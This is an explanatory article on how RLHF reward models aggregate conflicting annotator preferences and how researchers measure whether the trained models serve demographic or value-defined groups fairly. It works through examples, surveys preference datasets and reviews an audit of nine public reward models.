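# Measuring whether AI alignment treats conflicting values fairly

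## What happens to disagreement when a reward model is trained?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for adjusting a language model to people's judgements of its answers. The model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and can then produce many different answers to the same question, some good and some bad. Developers ask people to compare answers, then use the comparisons to train the model to give the kind people chose. This works well when people mostly agree, but they often disagree, sometimes because one of them misread an answer and sometimes because their values conflict. A growing number of researchers use statistics and voting theory to study whether the finished model serves some groups of people better than others, and how to tell.

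The method is still in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the company's crowd workers. *Rufus-Air* (2026) is an open recipe for turning a pretrained model into an assistant. Its RLHF stage uses a publicly available scoring model instead of collecting new human judgements, so whatever judgements went into that model carry over to the new assistant.

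### How the training works

The raw material is the preference pair: two answers to one prompt, with a record of which one an annotator chose. From many such pairs developers train a reward model, which gives any answer to a prompt a numerical score. Annotators never supply these scores. They only choose, so the developers need a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It makes the probability that someone chooses answer $a$ over answer $b$ depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

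$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 2.2 gives 0.9. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that a reward of 3 means nothing by itself, because adding the same constant to every reward does not change the differences.

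Training adjusts the scores until the recorded choices come out as probable as possible. If $y^+$ is the answer an annotator chose for prompt $x$ and $y^-$ the one they passed over, the quantity to minimise (the loss) is

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

A pair adds little to this sum when the model already scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one, and a lot when it scores the rejected answer higher. The formula contains no information about the annotator. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information like this, which affects the choice but is never given to the reward model.

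The last step trains the policy, which is the language model that produces the answers. The developers reward it for high scores and penalise it for drifting from the model it started as:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and fits the policy directly to the preference pairs. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) show in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that the two methods are equivalent in their idealised setting, so the arithmetic below applies to both.

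### Two opposed groups, one score

Suppose the annotators of a single pair of answers fall into two groups. (An annotator group is any set of people whose judgements researchers analyse together; demographics, stated views or similar choices may define it.) Group A makes up 80% of the annotators, and its members choose answer $a$ over answer $b$ with probability 0.9. Group B makes up the other 20%, and its members choose $a$ with probability 0.1. If everyone contributes equally, the pooled rate at which people choose $a$ is

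$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

The average loss per record is $-[0.74 \log \sigma(d) + 0.26 \log(1-\sigma(d))]$, where $d = r(a) - r(b)$ is the reward difference. Its slope is $\sigma(d) - 0.74$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(d) = 0.74$, which means $d = \ln(0.74/0.26) \approx 1.05$. So the reward model ranks $a$ first, which matches 90% of group A's choices and 10% of group B's.

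If the model were trained on group A alone, the difference would be $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$, and on group B alone it would be $-2.20$. Adding group B's choices to group A's therefore halves the margin but doesn't change the order. Gölz and colleagues describe the result of such a fit as the utility of a "mythical user", and in this example nobody in either group chooses $a$ 74% of the time.

The weights follow from the form of the loss. It is a sum over records, so its average can be split by group as $\mathcal{L} = \sum_g w_g \mathcal{L}_g$, where $w_g$ is group $g$'s share of the records. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), which proposes training for the worst-off group instead, shows that the minimum lies at the share-weighted average of the groups' choice probabilities. A group's share of the records can be far from its share of the annotators. If group B's members were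 still a fifth of the annotators but supplied 60% of the records, the pooled rate would be 0.42 and the model would rank $b$ first.

Averaging choice probabilities is also different from averaging rewards. The share-weighted average of the two groups' reward differences is $0.8 \times 2.20 - 0.2 \times 2.20 \approx 1.32$, while the fitted difference is 1.05. Both are positive here, but the signs can differ. If group A chose $a$ 92.5% of the time and group B chose it one time in a million, the pooled rate would still be 0.74 and the fitted difference 1.05, but the average reward would favour $b$ by about 0.75. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove the general result that no method can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous choices.

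It is easy to think of cases where this would hurt someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on getting into college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention it less. The majority gains slightly and the poorer students lose a great deal. (Even the average reward might miss this. Under Bradley–Terry a "strong" preference is simply a consistent one, and people can be perfectly consistent about trifles.)

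With more than two answers, a single set of scores cannot reproduce the pooled rates. Suppose there is a third answer $c$, which group A likes less than $b$ and group B likes more than $b$, both by the same margin of 2.20. People choose $a$ over $b$ 74% of the time, and $b$ over $c$ equally often. A single Bradley–Terry model that fits those two rates predicts that they choose $a$ over $c$ 89% of the time, but the true pooled rate is 79%. Training then produces the Bradley–Terry model closest to the pooled rates, as Pukdee and colleagues show, and in the idealised case its scores rank the answers by a voting rule called the Borda count.

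Many developers discard the minority's choices before training the reward model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) notes that prominent projects collect several judgements per pair and keep only the majority's choice. With three annotators drawn at random from the population above, the majority picks $a$ 83% of the time, and the fitted difference rises from 1.05 to 1.60. With a large panel, the majority almost always picks $a$, so group B's preference almost disappears from the data.

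Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority label helps less than the worked example suggests. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, trained reward models on two datasets with several annotators per pair. On pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, a model trained on majority labels from one of the datasets, MultiPref, gave the answer it scored higher an average probability of 0.79. Training on all the individual labels lowered this to 0.67. Both versions were about as decisive on pairs that divided the annotators as on pairs that did not. The model in the worked example learns the correct pooled rate, but a real reward model has only a few labels for each pair and must generalise from other prompts. These models evidently did not learn to recognise which pairs would divide people.

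### Conflict, noise and indifference

If the two groups were replaced with a uniform population in which everyone chooses $a$ 74% of the time, out of inattention or because the answers are close, the pooled rate would still be 0.74, so the loss function and the reward model would be the same. No analysis of the pooled choices can show whether a fifth of the annotators hold the opposite view or none do.

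Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove this for anonymous either/or choices in general. They add that some annotators may have no preference but must still pick an option on the form. If 48% of people firmly prefer $a$ and the other 52% toss a coin, $a$ again wins 74% of the time, even though nobody prefers $b$.

What does separate these cases is asking the same annotator twice. Saravanan and colleagues show that the rate at which two different people disagree, minus the rate at which one person disagrees with their own earlier answer, measures the lasting differences between people. (The gap is exactly half the variance, across people, of each person's chance of choosing $a$ minus their chance of choosing $b$.) For the populations above the numbers are:

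| Population | Pooled choice of $a$ | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with themselves | No preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80/20 split between opposed groups | 74% | 38% | 18% | 0% |
| Everyone chooses $a$ 74% of the time | 74% | 38% | 38% | 0% |
| 48% firmly for $a$, 52% indifferent | 74% | 38% | 26% | 52% |

With repeats alone, the last row would look like a mild conflict, because firm and indifferent people differ from one another. Identifying the indifferent people requires a form that lets them decline to choose. The proof also assumes that a person's second answer is independent of the first, given their views. This assumption fails if people remember what they said.

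One person's judgments can vary a lot. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, with their earlier choices hidden the second time. They preferred the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. If everyone were equally consistent, each person would be picking their favoured answer about 80% of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$). The sample is tiny, but if the true rate is anywhere near 68%, a good part of the disagreement between annotators could come from inconsistency within each person.

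In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some recorded choices express no preference at all. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. That is a big effect for a data-cleaning step, and if the members of one group are less consistent than others, the same step reduces that group's share of the data. Consistency checks also don't detect when annotators interpret the question differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting, and each may be perfectly consistent.

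Zhang and colleagues found that annotators disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. They read samples of these pairs and attributed most of the disagreement to factors such as length, formatting and ambiguous prompts. Factual mistakes and broken outputs played a part in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 ones. Much of the disagreement in everyday chat data therefore reflects real differences in taste rather than error. A smaller part comes from conflicts of value, such as when one annotator wants the model to refuse a request and another wants it to comply.

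### What "fair" can mean

Papers on the fairness of reward models address at least three questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

One is the degree to which a reward model or policy reflects the preferences of different groups equally well, which is called representational fairness. In the 80/20 example the model does badly, at 90% for one group and 10% for the other. A model can fit the population as a whole well and still do badly on this measure. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives the example of two equally large groups whose members choose an option with probability 0.8 and 0.2, and a model that assigns the groups 0.2 and 0.8. The model matches the overall rate of 0.5 exactly but reverses the two groups' preferences.

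Another question is whether the model treats the people mentioned in a prompt equally. Researchers test this with question sets such as BBQ (Bias Benchmark for Question Answering), which *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) uses with groups defined by age, disability, gender, physical appearance, race and religion. A reward model might show no bias in questions about Muslims and still be poor at predicting which answers Muslims prefer. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) compares average reward scores between demographic groups and finds significant differences in every reward model it covers. This comparison also doesn't measure how well a model predicts a group's preferences, because researchers can compute average scores without knowing which answers anyone in the group would choose.

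A separate question is whether the compromise between the judges is just. Group A and group B want opposite things, so a single ranking must go against one of them. The model could instead score $a$ and $b$ equally and break the tie at random, which would match half of each group's choices. It would then predict both groups equally well, but the overall match would fall from 74% to 50%. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the answers are about and what each group stands to lose, and accuracy figures measure neither. Shirali and colleagues, who favour the average reward on technical grounds, still call the choice of aggregation "inherently a social and policy question".

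### Where to measure

Researchers can look for unequal treatment in the data, the reward model or the policy. They can count how many records each group supplied and check what the developers removed from the data. The public release of HelpSteer2, for instance, leaves out the pairs on which annotators disagreed most, so an audit of that release would find less conflict than the annotators expressed. Researchers can also compare the reward model's ranking with each group's choices, as with the 90% and 10% above.

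The policy needs its own test because, as Halpern and colleagues stress, a reward model with good properties need not produce a policy that shares them. The policy that maximises the training objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. If the starting model gives only $a$ or $b$, equally often, and $\beta = 1$, the reward difference of 1.05 yields a policy that gives $a$ 74% of the time, the same as the pooled rate. If the starting model instead gave $a$ only 10% of the time, the policy would give it 24% of the time, and group B would mostly get its preferred answer, $b$, even though the reward model ranks $b$ below $a$. With an even start and a weaker penalty of $\beta = 0.25$, the policy gives $b$ only 1.5% of the time, though annotators chose it in 26% of the records.

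## Whose preferences are in the test data, and how are people grouped?

To compare a reward model's ranking with each group's choices, researchers need to know who made each choice, but many preference datasets don't record this. Anthropic's HH ("helpful and harmless") dataset contains 169,352 comparisons by 115 annotators, but Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) note in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that the release contains only aggregated preferences. Fairness audits therefore depend on the few datasets that record who made each choice.

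### The datasets

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records 8,011 conversations between 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers and 21 language models. The participants were born in 75 countries, and the British and American samples roughly match the census. Participants chose their own topics, with instructions to make some conversations about their values and some about a controversy. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. These ratings convert easily into preference pairs. They also give some idea of how strongly a person felt, although one person may give an 80 where another who felt the same would give a 60.

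Because PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, two groups' results can differ only because the groups asked about different things. Kirk and colleagues looked for near-identical prompts from different people and found, for example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants who all asked whether God exists. People still preferred different answers when the prompt was the same, but fourteen people is a small sample for comparing groups.

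DICES avoids this problem by giving everyone the same items. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, asked 123 Americans to read the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Raters answered 16 safety questions with "yes", "no" or "unsure", and a single "yes" counts as a verdict of unsafe. A companion set has 990 conversations and 173 raters from the United States and India. However, raters didn't compare two answers to the same prompt. Reward scores are only meaningful relative to other answers to the same prompt, so DICES can't give an agreement rate without further assumptions.

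Community Alignment, a dataset built by Zhang, Milli and their co-authors at Meta, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. In each comparison, the annotator picked the best of four answers. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so the dataset has some of the overlap between annotators that PRISM lacks. A language model wrote these shared prompts under instructions to avoid politics, health, hate speech, human rights and some other topics. The most divisive subjects are therefore more likely to appear in prompts that annotators wrote themselves, which other annotators did not judge.

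*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) groups preferences by Reddit community and does not identify individual people. It uses 12,149 posts from 6,919 communities, with about four comments per post, and estimates from the votes which comment each community preferred. Reddit publishes only upvotes minus downvotes, so Lin and Wei inferred the upvotes and treated each comment's share of them as its share of the community's preference. Smoothing aside, a comment with 90 upvotes and 10 downvotes counts for ten times as much as one with 9 and 1, even though the same proportion of voters liked each. The measure therefore partly reflects how many people saw each comment. The average of fewer than two posts per community is far too few to judge how well a model serves any one community, but patterns across many communities are more trustworthy. The best of 17 models picked the preferred comment 40%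 of the time, and accuracy was lower for communities with few subscribers.

| Dataset | Who judged | What they judged | Scale | Judgements per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | Answers to their own messages | Slider, 1–100 | Median 19 sets of answers |
| DICES-350 | 123 Americans (104 after quality checks) | Provocative chatbot conversations | Yes, no or unsure | All 350 conversations |
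| DICES-990 | 173 Americans and Indians | Provocative chatbot conversations | Yes, no or unsure | About 417 conversations on average |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 people in five countries | Answers to set prompts and their own | Best of four | Median 67 sets of answers |
| CommunityBench | Unidentified Reddit users | Comments on a post | Estimated share of upvotes | Unknown |

The choice of participants can change the conclusion. Kirk and colleagues simulated different samples of Americans choosing one model for everybody. When 100 white participants chose, the average result for the whole population was at least as good as when 100 representative participants chose, but the result for non-white participants was worse. No model was the favourite in more than 45% of the four-model comparisons it appeared in, so whichever model won, most people would have preferred another.

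### Demographic labels

A big advantage of demographic labels is that researchers can fix them before looking at anyone's choices. The labels also match the categories used in law and public debate. Wu and Bodhwani consider it defensible to use them to define and audit a population, but not to assume that a group has one characteristic viewpoint.

In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) asked 1,000 crowdworkers whether it would be unfair for a content moderator to delete one comment but keep another that made nearly the same remark about a different group of people. The comments were often toxic, and each person judged 20 pairs drawn from those that had most divided earlier annotators. The odds of accepting unequal treatment were 0.79 times as high for people whose education ended with high school as for people with a bachelor's degree, 0.81 times as high for independents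 as for Democrats, and 0.85 times as high for people aged 38 or over as for younger people. Gender made no difference, and the effects of race and of being a Republican rather than a Democrat were not statistically significant.

These effects are small. If half of the graduates accept unequal treatment, an odds ratio of 0.79 means that 44% of the high-school group accept it. With two groups of equal size, education would explain less than half a percent of the variance in answers. The rest comes from the comments, from differences between individuals with the same education, and from people's inconsistency.

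Nationality also explained little in a survey of 15,000 people in five countries by Zhang, Milli and their co-authors. The values people preferred in chatbot answers varied widely within each country but differed little between countries. The researchers suspect this is because the prompts were everyday and non-political. That would fit the literature review in *Beyond Consensus* (2026), which finds that group identity influences judgements mainly in socially charged tasks and does not consistently explain differences in tasks such as rating sentiment.

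A small average difference between groups can hide a sharp conflict on certain texts. *Who and What?* (2026) tests for this by crossing up to 19 annotator traits with over 300 text features. Suppose two groups agree on 95% of prompts and hold opposite views on the other 5%, and a reward model always prefers the response that group A favors. If people choose in line with their group's view 90% of the time, the model matches 90% of group A's choices and 86% of group B's. The gap is 4 points overall and 80 points on the contested prompts.

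The labels can also be too coarse. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a paper on slurs reclaimed by the communities they target, argues that comparing community members with outsiders misses the variety of views among members.

Lerner and colleagues also found that a model trained on one group's labels usually wasn't the best at predicting that group's labels. A classifier trained on white annotators' labels reached 58.4% balanced accuracy on non-white annotators' labels (50% is chance), while one trained on non-white annotators' labels reached only 55.6%. The amount of data from each group may partly explain this. The classifiers learned to predict what annotators thought the average American would say, because earlier data on personal opinions was too scarce, so the result may not hold for people's own preferences.

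### Intersections and small cells

Studying older Black women, rather than women in general, requires combining demographic categories, and the groups quickly become small. Lerner and colleagues combined gender, race, age and party to form 24 groups of between 5 and 377 annotators. A single model trained on everyone predicted the larger groups better than the smaller ones. They then trained a separate model for each demographic category and combined the models' predictions by vote, so that a category's influence no longer depended on how many labels it had supplied. This method was significantly more accurate than the single model in 9 of the 24 groups and significantly less accurate in none.

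Accuracy rose most in the smallest group, five older non-white Republican women, from 44.7% to 54.8%. I would not put much weight on that number because the group is so small.

The published margin of about five points comes from splitting the same data 20 different ways, so it leaves out the main uncertainty, which is whether these five women are typical of others like them.

DICES has the same difficulty despite its careful design. Aroyo and colleagues planned for twelve combinations of age and ethnicity with ten raters each. After recruitment and quality checks, they had 104 raters across three age groups and five ethnic groups. That is about seven per combination, so one rater can change the share of a group that gives a conversation a particular rating by about 14 percentage points. The quality checks also affected ethnic groups unevenly, removing 6 of the 29 Black raters and none of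 the 22 Latino raters.

Some researchers analyse only the larger groups. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compares language models with human content moderators in the ten largest groups formed by combining age, gender and region, so its results don't cover smaller groups. On three of its datasets, the models' judgements were least like those of men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and most like those of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. On another dataset, the pattern varied by model.

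### Clusters and simulated groups

Researchers can group people by the choices they make rather than by demographic labels. A common method, expectation-maximisation, alternates between estimating which group each person belongs to and fitting a reward model to each group. This can reveal conflicts that demographic questions would not, such as one between people who want blunt answers and people who want gentle ones.

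Clustering can find groups even in noise. Suppose people with no preferences toss a coin to choose between a long and a short answer in each of ten pairs. If those who picked the long answer at least six times form one cluster and those who picked it at most four times form another, the first cluster will have picked it about 66% of the time and the second about 34%. On ten new pairs, both would pick it about half the time. A cluster is therefore credible only if it predicts choices that weren't used to form it, and testing this takes many judgements per person. Community Alignment's median of 67 judgements per person is much better for this purpose than PRISM's 19. Even a stable cluster has no label, so an auditor who finds that a model serves it badly still has to find out who its members are.

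Researchers can also simulate groups. Zhang, Milli and their co-authors told GPT-4o to choose the answer that better expressed a single assigned value, such as tradition. Its choices matched hand labels 86% of the time on one value dimension and 78% on another. Since the experimenters decide what a simulated group wants, they can tell whether a training method has learned it, which is rarely possible with real people. But the results can't show how many real people hold that preference, or how much accuracy or warmth they would give up for it. Using language models in place of real annotators also raises other validity problems.

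### Preferences that the answers cannot reveal

Annotators can only choose among the answers they see, however carefully researchers group people. Zhang, Milli and their co-authors give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every answer is secular, religious annotators have to choose on some other basis, perhaps length or warmth. A reward model could then predict their choices very well, and an audit would report a high agreement rate for the group even though its members never saw the kind of answer they wanted.

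The study used two dimensions from the World Values Survey to measure how common this is. One runs from traditional values (religion, family, authority) to secular-rational ones, and the other from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression. Participants in the study's 15,000-person survey chose among answers that differed along these dimensions, and 21 language models answered the same prompts. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned secular and self-expressive. Only 41% of participants had preferences within the range the models covered.

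That figure probably overstates how badly ordinary answers serve people. Each participant also saw a default answer from the model Llama 3.3, and the main analysis drops every case in which they chose it. Americans chose it 61% of the time and Indians 35%, compared with 25% expected by chance. These cases were excluded because the default usually duplicated one of the value positions. That is reasonable for measuring variety in values, but many people evidently liked the default answer best.

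The finding about the candidate answers doesn't depend on this. Sets of four answers sampled independently from one model included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time, averaged across models. If every answer had the same independent chance of being traditional, that chance would be about 4%, and a set would need 23 answers instead of four to include a traditional one 60% of the time. Making the models' word choice more random did not reliably help.

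Their remedy is to have one model write all four answers together, with an instruction to "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. It raised coverage of traditional values to 60% and of survival values to 53%.

The researchers then tested whether deliberately varied answers improve training, using the simulated annotators and PRISM's prompts. They trained a small Llama model by direct preference optimisation to favour traditional values, and the same GPT-4o judge compared its answers with the original model's. The trained model won 49% of the time when the training answers were sampled independently from one model, about what chance would give. It won 56% of the time with PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and 81% with the deliberately varied answers. The results for survival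 values were similar (51%, 62% and 81%). However, when the small model was given examples in its prompt instead of being trained, varied answers did worse than PRISM's originals for survival values.

Community Alignment uses this method for its candidate answers, which makes it better suited than PRISM to detecting value conflicts. But by the paper's own measure, about 40% of the varied sets still lack a traditional answer. What counts as "diverse values" also depends on a model, so a view that the model rarely produces, or produces only as a caricature, can still be missing.

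### Does it matter whose feedback trains the model?

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI-26) tested how much the choice of annotators affects the trained model, compared with more technical choices. The study recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each rated five answers to gender-related prompts on a five-point scale for five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The answers came from a model without safety filtering, so many were unpleasant.

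Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. (These percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they presumably describe odds rather than distances on the scale.) Raters also disagreed a lot within each group. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when raters agree perfectly, was between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity in every group.

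The researchers then trained seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on different versions of the ratings, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and white participants' ratings gave 4.6 points more than Black participants' ratings. For toxicity, the group difference and the technical choices compare as follows:

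| Choice | Toxicity reduction, in points | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women's ratings or men's | – | 3.5 |
| Five-point scale or yes/no | 24.2 or 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Keep every rating or average them | 24.2 or 22.9 | 1.3 |
| Keep every rating or take the majority | 24.2 or 15.8 | 8.4 |
| Keep every rating or use only unanimous pairs | 24.2 or 3.9 | 20.3 |
| Direct preference optimisation or GRPO | 15.9 or 2.0 | 13.9 |

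GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers and rewards those that score above their average. The training method and the handling of disagreement mattered most. The rating scale mattered about as much as the choice of group.

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal and that inclusive methods improve safety. Their results support the narrower claim that throwing away information about how toxic people found an answer seems to hurt. Averaging worked nearly as well as keeping every rating, even though it also erases disagreement, since ratings of 1 and 5 have the same average as two ratings of 3. The unanimous condition also had far less training data, because raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers.

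Lower toxicity scores also don't show that a model serves any group better. GPT-4o-mini scored every model by the same standard of toxicity and emotional awareness, and its scores agreed with expert judgements 85% of the time. If conservative or Black participants have a different idea of what an emotionally aware answer looks like, a model that learned it accurately could score lower on emotional awareness. To find out which model served each group better, the researchers would have had to ask the group's members which model's answers they preferred.

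## Does the reward model predict every group's choices equally well?

The most direct way to test whether a reward model serves a group is to count how often it ranks pairs of answers the same way the group's members did. This requires no outside judge of quality, but it ignores a lot of information, so researchers have added measures from statistics and from older work on fair lending and sentencing. Several of those measures mean something different when applied to preference pairs.

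### Agreement rates

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, define the basic quantities. When a person rates several answers to one prompt, every two of those answers form a preference pair. The reward model agrees with the person on a pair if it gives the higher score to the answer the person rated higher. The agreement rate of group $s$ is

$$\alpha(s) = \frac{\text{pairs from group } s \text{ that the model ranks as the member did}}{\text{all pairs from group } s}$$

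The agreement disparity is the highest group rate minus the lowest, $\max_s \alpha(s) - \min_s \alpha(s)$. The worst-group score is the lowest group rate, $\min_s \alpha(s)$.

In the 80/20 example, group A's members choose $a$ 90% of the time, group B's members choose it 10% of the time, and the reward model ranks $a$ first. Here is that model next to two alternatives:

| Reward model | Group A | Group B | Everyone | Disparity | Worst-group score |
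| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranks $a$ first | 90% | 10% | 74% | 80 points | 10% |
| Ranks $b$ first | 10% | 90% | 26% | 80 points | 10% |
| Ranks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 50% |

Disparity and worst-group score each have the same value whether the model agrees with the majority or the minority, and both reach their best values when the model ranks at random.

When a model gets worse for every group, its disparity can improve even as its worst-group score falls. Suppose a model matches 75% of one group's choices and 65% of another's. If both rates fall to 60%, the disparity shrinks from 10 points to zero, while the worst-group score drops from 65% to 60%. Readers therefore need each group's agreement rate to interpret a low disparity.

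The agreement rate also depends on how pairs and ties are counted. It is an average over pairs, not people, so a PRISM participant who rated four answers contributes six pairs, while one who rated two contributes one. Li and colleagues record a 1 if the person rated the first answer strictly higher and a 0 otherwise, so two equal ratings count as a preference for the second answer. A reward model can match these ties only by luck. If it matches 65% of a group's real preferences but a tenth of the group's pairs are ties, the measured rate is about 63.5%. Groups that use the rating slider differently can therefore show different agreement rates even if the model predicts their real preferences equally well.

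### What F1, the Matthews correlation and calibration add

Li and colleagues also compute two standard scores for yes/no predictions. Both use the numbers of true positives (TP), false positives (FP), true negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN).

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The second is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no better than chance. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) recommends it because it is high only when a predictor does well in all four categories of the confusion matrix. Accuracy and F1 can be high on lopsided data even if the predictor never predicts the rarer outcome.

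The F1 score depends on which outcome counts as positive, and for preference pairs that choice is arbitrary. Li and colleagues count a preference for the first-listed answer as positive. If every pair in the 80/20 example lists $a$ first, the F1 score is 0.95 for group A and 0.18 for group B, a gap of 77 points. If every pair lists $b$ first, there are no true positives, so both scores are 0 and the gap disappears, although neither the model nor anyone's preferences have changed. If the order is random, F1 equals the agreement rate $\alpha$ and the Matthews correlation equals $2\alpha - 1$ (0.8 for group A and −0.8 for group B), so neither adds information beyond the agreement rate.

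RISE-Judge has the smallest disparity by location of the nine models Li and colleagues tested, at 2.7 points, but the second largest when measured by the Matthews correlation, at 10.0 points. If the order of the answers were random and ties were rare, the Matthews disparity would be about 5.4 points. I would not call this model fair or unfair by location based on either number.

The Matthews correlation is more useful when the positive label has a specific meaning. Suppose each pair contains one answer that refuses a request and one that complies, and a group prefers the compliant answer in 90% of pairs. A model that always ranks compliance first has an agreement rate of 90% and, counting compliance as positive, an F1 of 0.95. Its Matthews correlation is zero by the usual convention, because it never predicts when the group prefers a refusal.

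Calibration per group tests the size of the reward difference, which the agreement rate ignores. If a reward model is calibrated for a group, then when it gives answers a 70% chance of winning, for example, the group's members choose those answers 70% of the time. In the 80/20 example, the model gives $a$ a 74% chance, which is right for the population but 16 points too low for group A and 64 points too high for group B. Training on the majority vote of three annotators raises the probability to 83%. Neither group's agreement rate changes, but the error grows to 73 points for group B and shrinks to 7 for group A. Calibration matters because the policy's training uses the size of the reward, not just the ranking.

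### An audit of nine reward models

Li and colleagues applied these measures to nine publicly available reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They divided PRISM's participants by each of nine attributes in turn. For each attribute, the table shows the smallest and largest agreement disparity among the nine models, in percentage points, and the size of the smallest group compared.

| Attribute | Groups | People in smallest group | Smallest disparity | Largest disparity |
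| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Religion | 10 | 3 | 7.8 | 16.1 |
| English proficiency | 5 | 5 | 4.2 | 11.1 |
| Ethnicity | 7 | 8 | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| Location | 9 | 43 | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Marital status | 4 | 21 | 2.0 | 7.3 |
| Education | 8 | 3 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| Gender | 3 | 20 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Age | 6 | 95 | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| Employment | 7 | 43 | 1.3 | 5.3 |

Li and colleagues single out religion, ethnicity and location as the most serious. Groups defined by these three attributes also differed most in a survey where participants rated how much they cared about qualities such as creativity, safety and the values an answer reflects. This gives some independent reason to expect the models to have trouble with these attributes.

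The religion figures are the most striking but the least reliable. The comparison includes only three Sikh, five Hindu and six folk-religion participants, and the gap between the highest and lowest of ten groups tends to reflect chance results in the smallest ones. Location is better evidence because its smallest group has 43 people. The study's significance tests found differences by location in eight of the nine models and by gender in four, though such tests can mislead when each person supplies many pairs.

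The published figures show disparities and deviations from the average, but not each group's agreement rate. A religion gap of 16 points could mean 75% against 59%, or 60% against 44%. In the second case, the model would agree with the lower group more often if its ranking were reversed.

Li and colleagues suggest that the gaps arise because annotators come disproportionately from a few regions. This is plausible, but the training data do not record who the annotators were. Four of the nine models were trained partly on UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 made the judgements instead of people, so annotator demographics can't be the whole explanation.

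Two comparisons within the audit give a little evidence about why the disparities vary between models. RM-Mistral-7B and Eurus-RM-7B started from the same language model and trained on different mixtures of preference data. Their disparities were 14.9 and 9.9 points by religion, and 8.1 and 5.1 by location. This is the study's best evidence that the preference data matter. But the starting model seems to matter too. Two other models, both named GRM, trained on the same preference data from different starting models, and their disparities differ about as much, at 12.7 and 7.8 points by religion, and 2.3 and 7.3 by marital status.

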